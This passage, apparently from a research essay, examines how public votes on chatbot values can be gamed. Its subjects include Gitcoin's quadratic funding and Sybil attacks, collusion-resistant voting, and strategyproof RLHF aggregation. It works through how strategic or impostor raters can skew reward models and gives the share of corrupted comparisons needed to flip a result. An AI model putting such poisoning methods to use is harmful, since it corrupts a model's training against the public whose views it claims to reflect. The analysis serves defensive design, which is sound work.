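The best field evidence comes from a related rule for giving money to projects. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *Liberal Radicalism*, proposed quadratic funding as a way to pay for public goods, such as free software, which people can use without paying. Donors give what they like to a project, and a sponsor adds a match. If the donations are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, then

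match = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

If one donor gives $100, the square root is 10 and its square is 100, so the project receives $100 in total and the match is zero. If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the square of that sum is 10,000, so the match is $9,900 before any cap. In quadratic voting terms, the dollars are credits, their square roots are votes, and a project receives the square of its vote total.

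The match is meant to stop people from leaving others to pay. With 100 equal donors, each extra cent from one of them brings the project about a dollar. If all 100 benefit equally, the donor's share of the benefit from that dollar equals what the whole group would have gained from the cent alone. This gives the donor the right incentive to give, provided everyone acts independently. Buterin and colleagues also assume that the organisers can tell people apart.

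Two people can exploit the formula without any fake accounts. They each donate $1,000 to a sham project that passes its money back to them. The project receives (√1,000 + √1,000)², or $4,000, so they double their money.

The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin applied the rule. Its funding rounds usually have between $50,000 and $200,000 for matching, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025). Staff and volunteers vet the projects, and Gitcoin scales the matches to fit the pool. Most rounds also cap any one project's share. Pasquini (2020) found in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that the money runs out early in a round because matches grow so quickly with the number of donors. After that, any match that a sham project gets comes out of other projects' matches.

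Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes what it calls a Sybil attack on one round. A project called Crypto Babes Club had 207 donors, whose cryptocurrency wallets were created around the same time, gave similar amounts, and donated to nothing else. If each gave $1, the formula would produce a match of $42,642 before scaling and caps. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that one person controlled the wallets. A single advertisement that brought 207 newcomers to the site might leave similar records.

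Other cases apparently involved real people. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) reproduces an open offer of bribes for donations and cites an allegation of collusion over a grant in July 2020. Gitcoin let users report anyone who asked them to cheat, and received around 35 reports in its eighth round. The reports were unconfirmed, and participants who were happy with their bribes had no reason to report them.

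Gitcoin's donors could profit directly, so its record doesn't show how often people would collude over a chatbot's values, but it does show a problem that can arise without a secret agreement. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding gives too much to a project when donors care about each other's benefit as well as their own. In their example, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another. If the person who benefits from the second project has enough friends who donate out of kindness, that project receives almost the whole pool.

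Interviews with eight volunteers who had managed rounds support this concern. Six said the rule favoured the most popular projects too heavily. One described donors choosing projects they already knew or had connections to. The sample was small, but these volunteers saw the results most closely, and none worked for Gitcoin.

### Discounts for people who act alike

One repair reduces the match when the same people keep supporting the same projects. Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* starts by rewriting the match as a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair i and j contributes 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Buterin then multiplies each pair's contribution by

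k = M / (M + T)

where M is a setting that the organisers choose. T measures how much the pair's donations overlap, and is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over every project they both support. A pair with no history in common keeps nearly all its match, and a pair with a large overlap loses nearly all of it.

With M at $10, the two people with the sham project would get a match of about $19.80 instead of $2,000. However much they donated, the match could not exceed 2M, or $20. But the limit for a group of n accounts is M × n × (n − 1), which is $99,000 for 100 coordinated accounts. The discount therefore does much less to stop an attacker with many accounts.

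The discount would also have done little about Crypto Babes Club. If each wallet gave $1, any two of them would overlap by only $1, and the match would fall by 9%. Regular users who each gave $1 to the same ten projects would lose half their match. With a fixed pool, the discount could therefore shift money from regular users to the suspicious wallets.

Cluster matching handles this case better. A program sorts donors into clusters by the projects they support, and Gitcoin puts the donations of people with the same pattern "under the same square root". If C₁, C₂ and so on are the clusters' total donations, a project receives

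(√C₁ + √C₂ + …)²

All 207 wallets would fall into one cluster because they supported only one project, so their $207 would earn no matching funds. A hundred donors giving $1 each, split evenly among four clusters, would earn $300 in matching funds instead of $9,900.

Connection-oriented cluster match, which Gitcoin now uses, lets a donor belong to several clusters to different degrees. The program estimates how similar donors are, including through indirect connections, and reduces the match for projects whose donors are closely connected. Miller and colleagues report that 89% of Gitcoin's funding rounds since the method was introduced have used it, distributing just over $4 million. Their simulations also favour it when donors care about each other. However, the designers ran these simulations themselves, and wide adoption suggests that organisers like the results but does not show that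 the results are more accurate. Gitcoin also reports that the allocation of money improved by about 50%, but does not explain how it measured this.

Attackers can adapt to either discount. Jiajia and colleagues describe splitting one project into several small ones and giving each a mostly separate set of donors, though they had seen no reports of this. They suggest flagging any project whose donations are arranged almost perfectly to maximise the match, regardless of how its organisers did it. This could also flag honest communities that happen to donate efficiently, so a human would presumably need to review those cases.

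### Real communities that vote alike

The main objection to these discounts is that people in a real community often agree. In the discussion under Buterin's proposal, one reader asks about people who care deeply about climate change and support every project on it. Buterin concedes that the discount works against genuinely strong preferences. But he argues that close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure or taxes, and so need less help from the match. He thinks it is better to subsidise cooperation between groups that normally agree on little.

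This defence is reasonable when the prize is a subsidy, since a community that loses its matching funds can still fund its own project. It is much weaker for chatbot values. A religious minority can't use its solidarity to change how a widely used chatbot talks about its faith, and the survey may be its only chance to influence the developer.

Cluster matching can also reverse the result that made quadratic voting attractive. In the opening example, 20 people who cared strongly cast 200 votes and beat 90 mild opponents, who cast 180. Suppose the 20 belong to a minority whose members agree on most issues, so the program puts them in one cluster. Together they spent 2,000 credits, which now give them √2,000 votes, or about 45. The 90 opponents have little else in common and fall into nine clusters of ten. Each cluster spent 40 credits and gets about 6.3 votes, so the opponents get about 57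 in total. The minority now loses, although nobody has changed their mind or broken a rule.

If the program had put all 90 opponents in one cluster, they would have had only 19 votes and the minority would have won. So the result depends on how the program draws the clusters, which participants can't easily check. Group-aware consensus uses similar information to strengthen like-minded minorities instead.

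Gitcoin acknowledges part of this problem, saying that its method may disadvantage new projects and communities with a narrow focus, and advises against using it in tight-knit groups. Organisers can also blend the method's results with those of ordinary quadratic funding. This would reduce the penalty for real communities but also let colluders keep more of their gains.

No setting can separate a conspiracy from a community that votes the same way. Four employees whose company orders them to support a principle could cast the same votes as members of a congregation who discussed it after a service. Gitcoin's own explanation calls the line between bad collusion and healthy cooperation "fuzzy and pointless", because both have the same effect on funding, but the line matters to a developer who has to decide whose votes to discount.

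Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that votes can't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable. He defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits the person who took it. This includes both killing one's opponents and teaching ethics, so a developer needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Because that standard affects whose values count and how, it helps determine the combined result, and deriving it from that result would be circular.

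An earlier vote on the standard wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would first have to decide who could take part and what counted as cheating. Baum suggests three other sources for a standard. Existing law may already forbid an action. A theory of fair voting may show that the action improves the process, as a campaign that wins women the vote does, or makes it worse. Or an ethical theory that doesn't depend on votes may condemn it. Under any of these standards, the company's order to its employees looks worse than the congregation's discussion because the employees may fear for their jobs, but judging this requires facts about pressure and consent that the votes don't contain.

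Baum's argument leaves a lot of power with whoever designs the vote. He warns that designers could choose, from several defensible rules, the one most likely to give the result they want. A developer could do this by adjusting M or redrawing the clusters after seeing the votes. Publishing these settings before voting begins would limit this, though a developer who can predict the vote well could still choose settings that favor the result it wants.

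### Votes that nobody can prove

Secret ballots make collusion harder without penalising people for being alike. Colluders need to trust each other, and a briber has little reason to pay for a vote that the seller can't prove. *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that votes should be so private that even the voter can't prove how they voted. Hiding names isn't enough, because a person who wants to sell a vote will willingly show it to the buyer.

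MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is a system for this kind of voting on the blockchain Ethereum. Jiajia and colleagues list it among the defences that organisers have adopted against collusion. It works as follows:

1. Each voter registers a public key, which the system uses to check that later messages come from them.
2. The voter sends encrypted messages that only a coordinator can read. A message can cast votes or replace the voter's key with a new one.
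3. The coordinator ignores any vote signed with a key that the voter had already replaced.
4. After voting closes, the coordinator publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that it counted the valid messages correctly.

A bribed voter can show the briber a message with the agreed vote, but the briber can't tell whether it counts, because the voter may have secretly replaced their key beforehand. The fake tokens in Ford's voting booth work on the same principle. The coordinator can't change the result without being detected, but it can read everyone's votes and could reveal them to a briber. If the developer is the coordinator, participants also have to trust it with their opinions.

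Secret ballots would make Ana and Ben's trade riskier, because each could break the deal without the other knowing. Secrecy would do little to stop friends who trust each other, and it wouldn't stop one person with 20 accounts, who doesn't have to prove a vote to anyone. A voter could also give someone else the whole account, including every key, before voting begins.

Sharing research data in the usual way could undo the protection by letting participants prove how they voted. If a developer publishes each participant's votes without names, a briber could ask someone to spend 37 credits on one unimportant principle and 11 on another, then look for that combination in the published file. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish only totals, which would make it harder for outside researchers to look for signs of collusion.

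### What Inclusive.AI tested

One example of quadratic voting on AI behaviour comes from the research tool Inclusive.AI. For *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024; not the Sharma team that met impostors in Australia), 114 people in the United States watched part of a 2020 presidential debate and read GPT-4's interpretation of it. They discussed the interpretation with an AI system and then with each other. Over 48 hours, they voted on whether to keep the model as it was, add more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or add analysis of the speakers' emotions.

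Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four voting systems. Half used quadratic voting, in which 4 tokens gave 2 votes, and half used weighted voting, in which votes were proportional to tokens. Within each half, either everyone had the same number of tokens or 20% of participants held 80% of them.

| Voting rule | Distribution of tokens | Participants | Average satisfaction, out of 5 | Average share of tokens spent on "more specific facts" |
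|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Equal | 29 | 3.89 | 43% |
| Quadratic | 20% hold 80% | 30 | 4.17 | 33% |
| Weighted | Equal | 27 | 3.96 | 39% |
| Weighted | 20% hold 80% | 28 | 3.93 | 40% |

The study mainly measured perceptions, with participants rating statements about the vote's fairness, their own influence, and whether the distribution of power might cause unexpected outcomes. Statistical tests linked quadratic voting and equal power to more favourable views of the process. Yet average satisfaction was highest for quadratic voting with unequal power, though with about 30 people in each group, small differences are weak evidence. The option of more specific facts received the largest average share of tokens in all four groups, so there is no sign that the voting rule changed the most popular choice.

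Sharma and colleagues say that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment can't support this, because no group used one person, one vote. It also didn't test collusion, although the group discussions would have given participants a chance to arrange vote trades.

Inclusive.AI uses Web3Auth to create a separate digital wallet for each user. The wallet links votes to a login but doesn't show that each login belongs to a different person. The study describes no check for personhood. It recruited participants through CloudResearch, so any protection against duplicate participants came mainly from that company's panel.

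That gap would matter more outside a small paid study. When 20% of participants hold 80% of the tokens, each of these large holders has 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary participant. Quadratic voting reduces their advantage on a single issue from 16 times as many votes to four times. But a large holder who could split the tokens across 16 wallets would regain the full advantage.

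## Training methods that limit strategic answers

A developer who can't keep every dishonest answer out of the data can still combine the answers in a way that makes dishonesty less useful. Ideally, the rule for combining them is strategyproof, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five people say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal. Their ideals are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70, so the mean of their honest answers is 44. If the person whose ideal is 60 exaggerates and answers 100, the mean rises to 52, which is closer to what that person wants.

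The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Here it is 40, and it stays at 40 if the person whose ideal is 60 answers 100 instead. That person could change it only by answering below 40, which would move it further from 60. Nobody else can gain by misreporting either, because people above the median can only pull it down and people below it can only push it up. The median is therefore strategyproof when people only want the result to be near their ideal.

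Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that extreme answers barely affect the median. They cite the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest at a fair, where around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would have raised the mean by thousands of pounds but barely changed the median.

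The drawback of using the median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If the two people who wanted the most bluntness had both asked for 100, the median would still be 40. Another problem is that most training data consist of comparisons between answers, and it is less obvious how to take a median of those.

### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule a developer is using when fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count:

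BC(a) = the average, over all the answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

Voting theorists have long known that this rule gives people a reason to misreport, because they can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. An answer gets two points from each rater who ranks it first and one from each who ranks it second, so A wins with an average of 1.30 points to B's 1.20.

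The raters who prefer B then pretend to like A least. A falls to 0.85 points, while B keeps its 1.20 and wins. In practice, these raters would only have to choose C over A whenever the two were paired. But they would need to know that A was the answer to beat, and a rater who sees a few random pairs may not know this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where raters disagree. A developer can then avoid answers whose range extends very low. In one test, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13% of the time with this method, down from 25%. The method wasn't meant to deter misreporting, and it might create a new opportunity for it. Because the test judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, slightly more than 1% of raters could in principle give an answer a very low score by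 pretending to hate it.

### A median of raters' tastes

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the median to comparisons. In their model, k raters each compare n pairs of answers that the developer has chosen. Every answer has d measurable features, such as detail or warmth, and a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of them:

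reward = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + … + θ_d × (feature d)

The weights θ differ from person to person, and raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would, in order to get a final model that does well by their real weights.

The paper shows that raters who misreport their preferences can manipulate two existing methods that model people separately: MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises the raters' total reward. To illustrate the second, suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. A balanced answer has half a unit of each, while a detailed answer has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, with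 a weight of −1, the balanced answer's total drops to 0.5 and the detailed answer wins. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

A single liar can do far more damage to the method that maximises total reward. In another of the paper's examples, a rater slightly prefers one answer, so they claim to care strongly about a feature of it that nobody actually cares about. That answer wins, and everyone else gets nothing. In the example, though, the liar can claim feelings as strong as those of all the other raters combined. A developer could weaken the attack by putting every rater's weights on the same scale.

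Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any completely strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of people giving feedback. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. Under that theorem, if at least three options can win and the voting rule doesn't involve chance, the only strategyproof rule is to let one particular voter decide everything. Strategyproof rules that use chance can do little more than pick such a voter at random or limit the choice to two options.

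Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them. Choosing that answer would give a total reward of nearly 10, compared with about 1 for a dictator's favourite.

The paper gets around this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Its algorithm then works as follows:

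1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which is wider for raters with fewer comparisons.
3. For each feature, find every median that is possible if all the raters' true weights lie within their margins.
4. Score each candidate model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

If raters could state their exact weights, nobody could gain by lying. Because the algorithm has to estimate them, small errors can occasionally make a lie worthwhile. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is no more than

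constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ is larger when a rater's comparisons say little about some of the ways the model could behave. Four times as many comparisons from each rater roughly halve this limit.

Participants in PRISM had about five conversations each, which would give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. Adding raters doesn't solve the problem, because the upper bound on the model's shortfall from the best total includes a term that grows with k√(d/n). A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term from growing.

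The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful for language, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. If it does hold, the algorithm in effect takes a majority vote on each feature. The best model pushes a feature as high as possible if the median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so including the feature would raise total reward, but the median is −1, so the model avoids it. The paper's proof that the algorithm approaches the best possible total assumes the median is close to the mean, which isn't true when tastes are lopsided, as they are when a minority has strong views.

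### Inferring the size of each group

In June 2025, Kim and colleagues published a method that allows some lying but limits what liars can achieve. It aims for population-proportional alignment, in which a model gives each answer roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. The method estimates the size of each group from people's comparisons of answers, so nobody has to say which group they belong to.

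Everyone whose favourite is A should choose A over any other answer. The share of people who like A best therefore can't be larger than A's share of the vote against its toughest rival. In the three-answer example, A gets 55% against B and 75% against C, so at most 55% of people can have A as their favourite. If uᵢ is this upper limit for answer i, the model gives that answer with probability

uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

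where M is the number of answers. The table applies this formula to the earlier example and compares it with ordinary RLHF, which gives only the answer with the highest Borda count if there is no penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Answer | Raters who like it best | RLHF, everyone honest | RLHF, after the lie | Proportional method, everyone honest | Proportional method, after the lie |
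|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 0% | 44% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 0% | 100% | 36% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

The lie still helps B, but only by nine percentage points instead of 100. In this case it brings every answer to its correct share.

In general, a group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite answer's share above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. This limit is loose, since it would allow a 10% group to raise its favourite to 55% of the answers. A tighter limit is u/(u + 1 − w). For the group that prefers B, this is 45%, exactly the share it reached by lying.

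The estimates of group size can be quite wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. Their pooled pairwise comparisons would be the same if two thirds ranked the answers A, B, C and one third ranked them C, B, A, although nobody would then have B as a favourite. No method that uses only the pooled comparisons can distinguish these populations.

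Kim and colleagues tested manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that misreported raised the probability of its favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under one version of the new method. When they trained language models, they measured how proportional the answers were, not how easily a group could manipulate them.

A low estimate of what people can gain by lying is only as reliable as the search for profitable lies behind it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this problem in AI systems that learn to run auctions. Developers train these systems so that bidders gain little by lying, and they estimate that gain by searching for the most profitable lie. If the search is weak, a system can look safe in training and then fail when a bidder finds a lie that the search missed.

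The guarantee covers a group that changes its answers, but not one that adds false accounts to look larger. In the earlier health-risk example, 1,000 genuine raters wanted a chatbot to state the risks plainly, but 31 impostors made it stay neutral half the time under MaxMin-RLHF. Under the proportional method, the impostors would get neutral answers about 3% of the time, which matches their share of the raters. Claiming to belong to a minority wouldn't help them, because the method ignores declared identity. But if they had 250 accounts, the chatbot would stay neutral 20% of the time, and the developer couldn't tell from the comparisons alone that those accounts were false.

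Because the method gives every group a share, it also gives one to impostors. Even 3% is more than they would get from ordinary RLHF, which would let the majority win nearly every time.

### Which procedures are strategyproof

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues identified a family of strategyproof alignment procedures. Like Kleine Buening's team, they assume that people's tastes are weighted sums of features, but they skip the problem of estimating the weights. They also assume that the model chooses between only two answers.

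Under voting by issues, the developer records which of two answers each person prefers but not how strongly they prefer it. A formula turns these votes into the probability that the model gives each answer. The only requirements are that an extra vote never makes an answer less likely and that the model always gives an answer everyone prefers. People therefore gain nothing by exaggerating their preferences, and voting for the answer they like less can't help them and may make that answer more likely.

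One method in this family is random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random for each question and follows that person's choice. If 70% of people prefer an answer, the model gives it 70% of the time. The paper shows that a developer can usually get the same effect on everyone's welfare from a single trained model, without storing a separate model for each participant.

The paper proves that a procedure is strategyproof only if it works like a menu for each participant. The other people's reports determine what is on the menu, and the participant gets whichever item they like best. The paper doesn't turn this into an explicit list of every strategyproof procedure, which is a long-standing open problem even for simple lotteries over a few options.

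Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters never make random errors and the training questions match the ones the model will face. This seems to contradict the Borda finding, but the two analyses appear to differ in how the developer uses the reward model. In the proof, the trained model chooses between two answers in a way that mirrors how raters split. In the Borda analysis, the developer looks for the highest-scoring answer among many, so raters can gain by ranking a rival to their preferred answer lower than they honestly would. Real training usually pushes a model hard towards high scores, so the Borda analysis is the better guide to how people could manipulate it.

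Random dictatorship can also greatly reduce welfare. In the worst case, a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, and the majority nearly always gets its way. The losses were limited in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and Meta's Community Alignment data. But some of the Community Alignment annotators would have been better off with a model that chose at random than with random dictatorship, and the same was true of pooled RLHF.

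### One person with many accounts

These guarantees all assume a fixed list of participants. They limit what a person can gain by changing an answer, but not what the person can gain by answering several times. In the bluntness example, the person whose ideal is 60 could open two more accounts and answer 100 from each. The seven answers would then be 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 100 and 100, and the median would be 60. Under random dictatorship, every extra account gives the person another chance of being picked. Conitzer's voting rules remove the reward for extra accounts, but in exchange they often ignore what most people want.

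The median is less vulnerable to collusion among real people, at least on a single question. If everyone who wants a chatbot blunter than the median agrees to answer 100, the median stays the same, because their answers were already above it. With several questions, they could still trade votes.

The danger is greatest when a developer takes the median within a small group. Suppose 12 people in a survey say they belong to some minority, but seven are impostors who all answer 100. The two middle answers, the sixth and seventh, are then both 100, so the group's median is 100 whatever the five real members say.

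Six impostors may be enough, depending on how the developer handles the two middle answers. Dietrich and List mention taking the lower one or choosing between them at random. If the choice is random, the impostors win half the time. Fewer impostors can still do harm. If eight real members answer 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, and four impostors answer 100, the midpoint between the two middle answers rises from 45 to 65.

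A median across all 1,000 people in the survey would be far harder to control, since that would take about 500 false answers, but the 12 people would have almost no influence on it. A developer who wants to know what a small group thinks has to accept weaker protection against false answers or find better evidence of who belongs to the group.

Research on corrupted training data is closer to the problem of false accounts, because it doesn't matter in this research whether one attacker or many produced the bad data. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several such studies, which assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the comparisons. Some let the attacker only reverse people's choices, while another also lets the attacker alter the material that people compare. The studies generally aim to learn preferences close to the right ones as long as the fraction is small.

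How small it has to be depends on how closely people are divided. If a share p of honest comparisons favours an answer and all the false ones favour its rival, the rival comes out ahead once the false share of the data exceeds

1 − 1/(2p)

To overturn the honest majority's answer, strategic raters must make up about 9% of all raters when honest raters split 55 to 45, but about 44% when they split 90 to 10. Contested questions are therefore the easiest to corrupt, and they are also where developers most want to hear from different groups.

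A method that protects the majority view by discounting unusual comparisons also risks discounting those of a genuine minority, which are unusual too. A developer who assumes that 5% of the data is false would be badly wrong about a group in which most claimed members are impostors.

### Paying people to be honest

Developers can also try to reward people for answering honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects RLHF with two older ideas from economics, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum. Both base a person's payment on other people's answers, so they can reward truthful opinions when there is no correct answer to check against.

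Peer prediction relies on the fact that a person's own opinion says something about what others are likely to think. Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, give an example with 100 people that fits this case. Before seeing the answer, a rater has a two-thirds chance of finding it acceptable. A rater who does so should expect 80% of the others to agree. One who finds it unacceptable should expect 60% to agree. The developer compares each rater with all the others and pays the average of these amounts:

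| Rater's report | Payment if the other person says "acceptable" | Payment if the other person says "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| "Unacceptable" | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone else is honest, a rater who finds the answer unacceptable expects a reward of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52 for saying so and 0.20 for lying. A rater who finds it acceptable expects 0.68 for honesty and 0.36 for lying.

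But raters could each earn even more, 0.92, by all saying "acceptable" every time. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes the general weakness that honesty is not guaranteed to earn the highest reward.

 

By Han and colleagues' formula, as few as 28 of the 100 raters can profit by agreeing to say "acceptable" whatever they think. The group needs 45 if members refuse any deal that would lose them money on answers they dislike. A different payment formula that Han and colleagues try raises the minimum of 28 only to 29. One person with 28 accounts could profit in the same way without having to trust anyone.

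Better designs help only up to a point. The original version of peer prediction requires the developer to know in advance how opinions are distributed. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), Kong and Schoenebeck designed a version without this requirement, in which honesty pays more than most other arrangements. But they also proved that, for a large class of such designs, honesty can't pay more than certain schemes in which people agree to swap the labels, for example by saying "acceptable" when they mean "unacceptable". *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) concludes that no payment scheme can enforce honesty if all participants can collude and pay each other.

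The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people to give their own answer and also predict how others will answer, as *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) describes. People earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, and for accurate predictions. A coordinated group could exploit this by all choosing the same answer while predicting that hardly anyone will. They would lose some money on their predictions, but their answer would look surprisingly popular.

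These payments may also confuse people. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) discusses an experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort. Clearer instructions might also have changed the result, because nobody had told participants that honesty could be a good strategy.

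A more basic problem for pluralistic alignment is that peer prediction assumes raters see the same thing slightly differently, so that each person's opinion is evidence of everyone else's. But members of a minority often know that most people disagree with them. Suppose a rater finds an answer offensive but knows that 90% of the others will call it acceptable. Under the payments in the table, this rater earns 0.32 by answering honestly and 0.80 by lying. The developer could compare minority members only with each other, but would then have to rely on what people say about their identity.

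The payments also don't deter someone who cares more about the result than the money. In Han and colleagues' example, a lone liar loses 0.32 in pay per answer. If the amounts are in dollars, 1,000 false answers would cost the liar about $320.

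## Who decides who belongs to a group

Many defences against false answers, such as taking a median within a small group, work only if the developer knows who belongs to the group. Most developers rely on self-declaration, but some institutions that give out votes, jobs or university places by group have tried stricter rules.

### The case for taking people's word

One argument for self-identification is that outsiders cannot verify many identities. Whether someone is bisexual or a believing Muslim depends largely on what they feel or believe, and nobody has better evidence of that than they do. A developer who demanded proof would measure something else, such as attendance at a mosque. The argument is weak for age and nationality, which governments record.

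A second argument is that officials have a bad record of classifying people. Under South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, officials assigned everyone a race and sometimes put members of one family in different categories. A less brutal example is Finland, where until 2025 the law let people vote for the parliament of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, if an ancestor appeared as a "Lapp" in old tax, land or population registers. The Sámi Parliament objects in *The Parliament of Finland has passed the amendment* that this label recorded people's livelihood rather than their ethnicity.

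Proving membership in a group can also endanger people. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. However, this is mainly a reason not to keep the evidence, since a checker could look at a document without storing it.

A gatekeeper can turn people away for disagreeing. If bishops decided who counted as Catholic in a survey about contraception, they might leave out the Catholics who use it. The survey would then overstate how much Catholics agree with the church.

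Only the first of these arguments gives a reason to think self-identification is accurate. The others are about the harm that checking does, and they are weaker if the group itself does the checking, destroys the evidence afterwards and lets people appeal.

International law treats self-identification as the starting point. The UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, in *General Recommendation 8, Membership of racial or ethnic groups based on self-identification* (1990), advised states to rely on it "if no justification exists to the contrary", so a person's statement is presumed correct unless good evidence overturns it. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty on Indigenous and tribal peoples, calls self-identification "a fundamental criterion" in Article 1(2), but the same article also includes other criteria, such as descent from the people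 who lived in a region before colonisation.

Censuses have also moved towards letting people state their own race. In the United States, census takers usually decided a person's race by looking at them until 1960, when many households began to fill in the forms themselves. Brazil's census also asks people to state their own colour or race. A census is an easy case for self-declaration, though, because an individual gains almost nothing by ticking a different box.

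### The case against relying on it alone

Belonging to a people is partly a relationship with its other members, so one person's statement can't settle it, and someone can sincerely believe they belong and be wrong. Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives Indigenous peoples the right to determine their own identity or membership according to their customs, and to choose the members of their institutions by their own procedures. Article 9 gives individuals the right to belong to a community in line with its customs.

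False claims of membership also take representation away from real members. If a panel reserves ten seats for a group and outsiders fill four of them, the group loses those four seats, even if the outsiders mean well. This loss does not depend on any right specific to Indigenous peoples, so the argument also applies to groups such as disabled people or veterans.

Article 33 probably doesn't give the Sámi, or any other people, legal control over who may answer an AI company's survey, because the survey isn't one of their institutions. But if the company publishes "what the Sámi want from chatbots", it is describing them as a people, so they have a strong moral claim to a say in whom it counted as Sámi.

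### The Sámi Parliament's electoral roll

About 10,000 Sámi live in Finland. Their parliament has 21 members, decides matters of Sámi language and culture, and distributes grants. Finnish authorities must also negotiate with it about plans that affect the Sámi, such as mining in their homeland, so outsiders may want a vote.

Under the old law, voters for Finland's Sámi Parliament had to consider themselves Sámi and meet one of three conditions. Either they, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language, they descended from someone listed as a Lapp in the old registers, or they had a parent who had been, or could have been, on the electoral roll. The parliament's election committee applied these rules. People it rejected could appeal to the parliament's board, and then to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court.

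From 2011, the court began to admit people who met none of the three conditions. On 30 September 2015, it ruled on 182 appeals and ordered the parliament to admit 93 people. It based most of these admissions on what it called an "overall consideration", which included how strongly the applicants considered themselves Sámi. In one case, it agreed that a woman met none of the conditions but admitted her because of her devotion to Sámi language and culture. In another, it admitted one sibling and rejected the other. According to the complaint that followed, they had the same family history and differed only in how they described their identity.

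Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then the Sámi Parliament's president, brought that complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights. In *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019), the Committee agreed that Finland had violated her right to take part in public affairs. It found that the court, by setting the conditions aside, had stopped using reasonable and objective criteria and had interfered with the Sámi people's right to decide who is Sámi. The Committee also reasoned that diluting an Indigenous community's vote can harm every member, and it told Finland to review the law.

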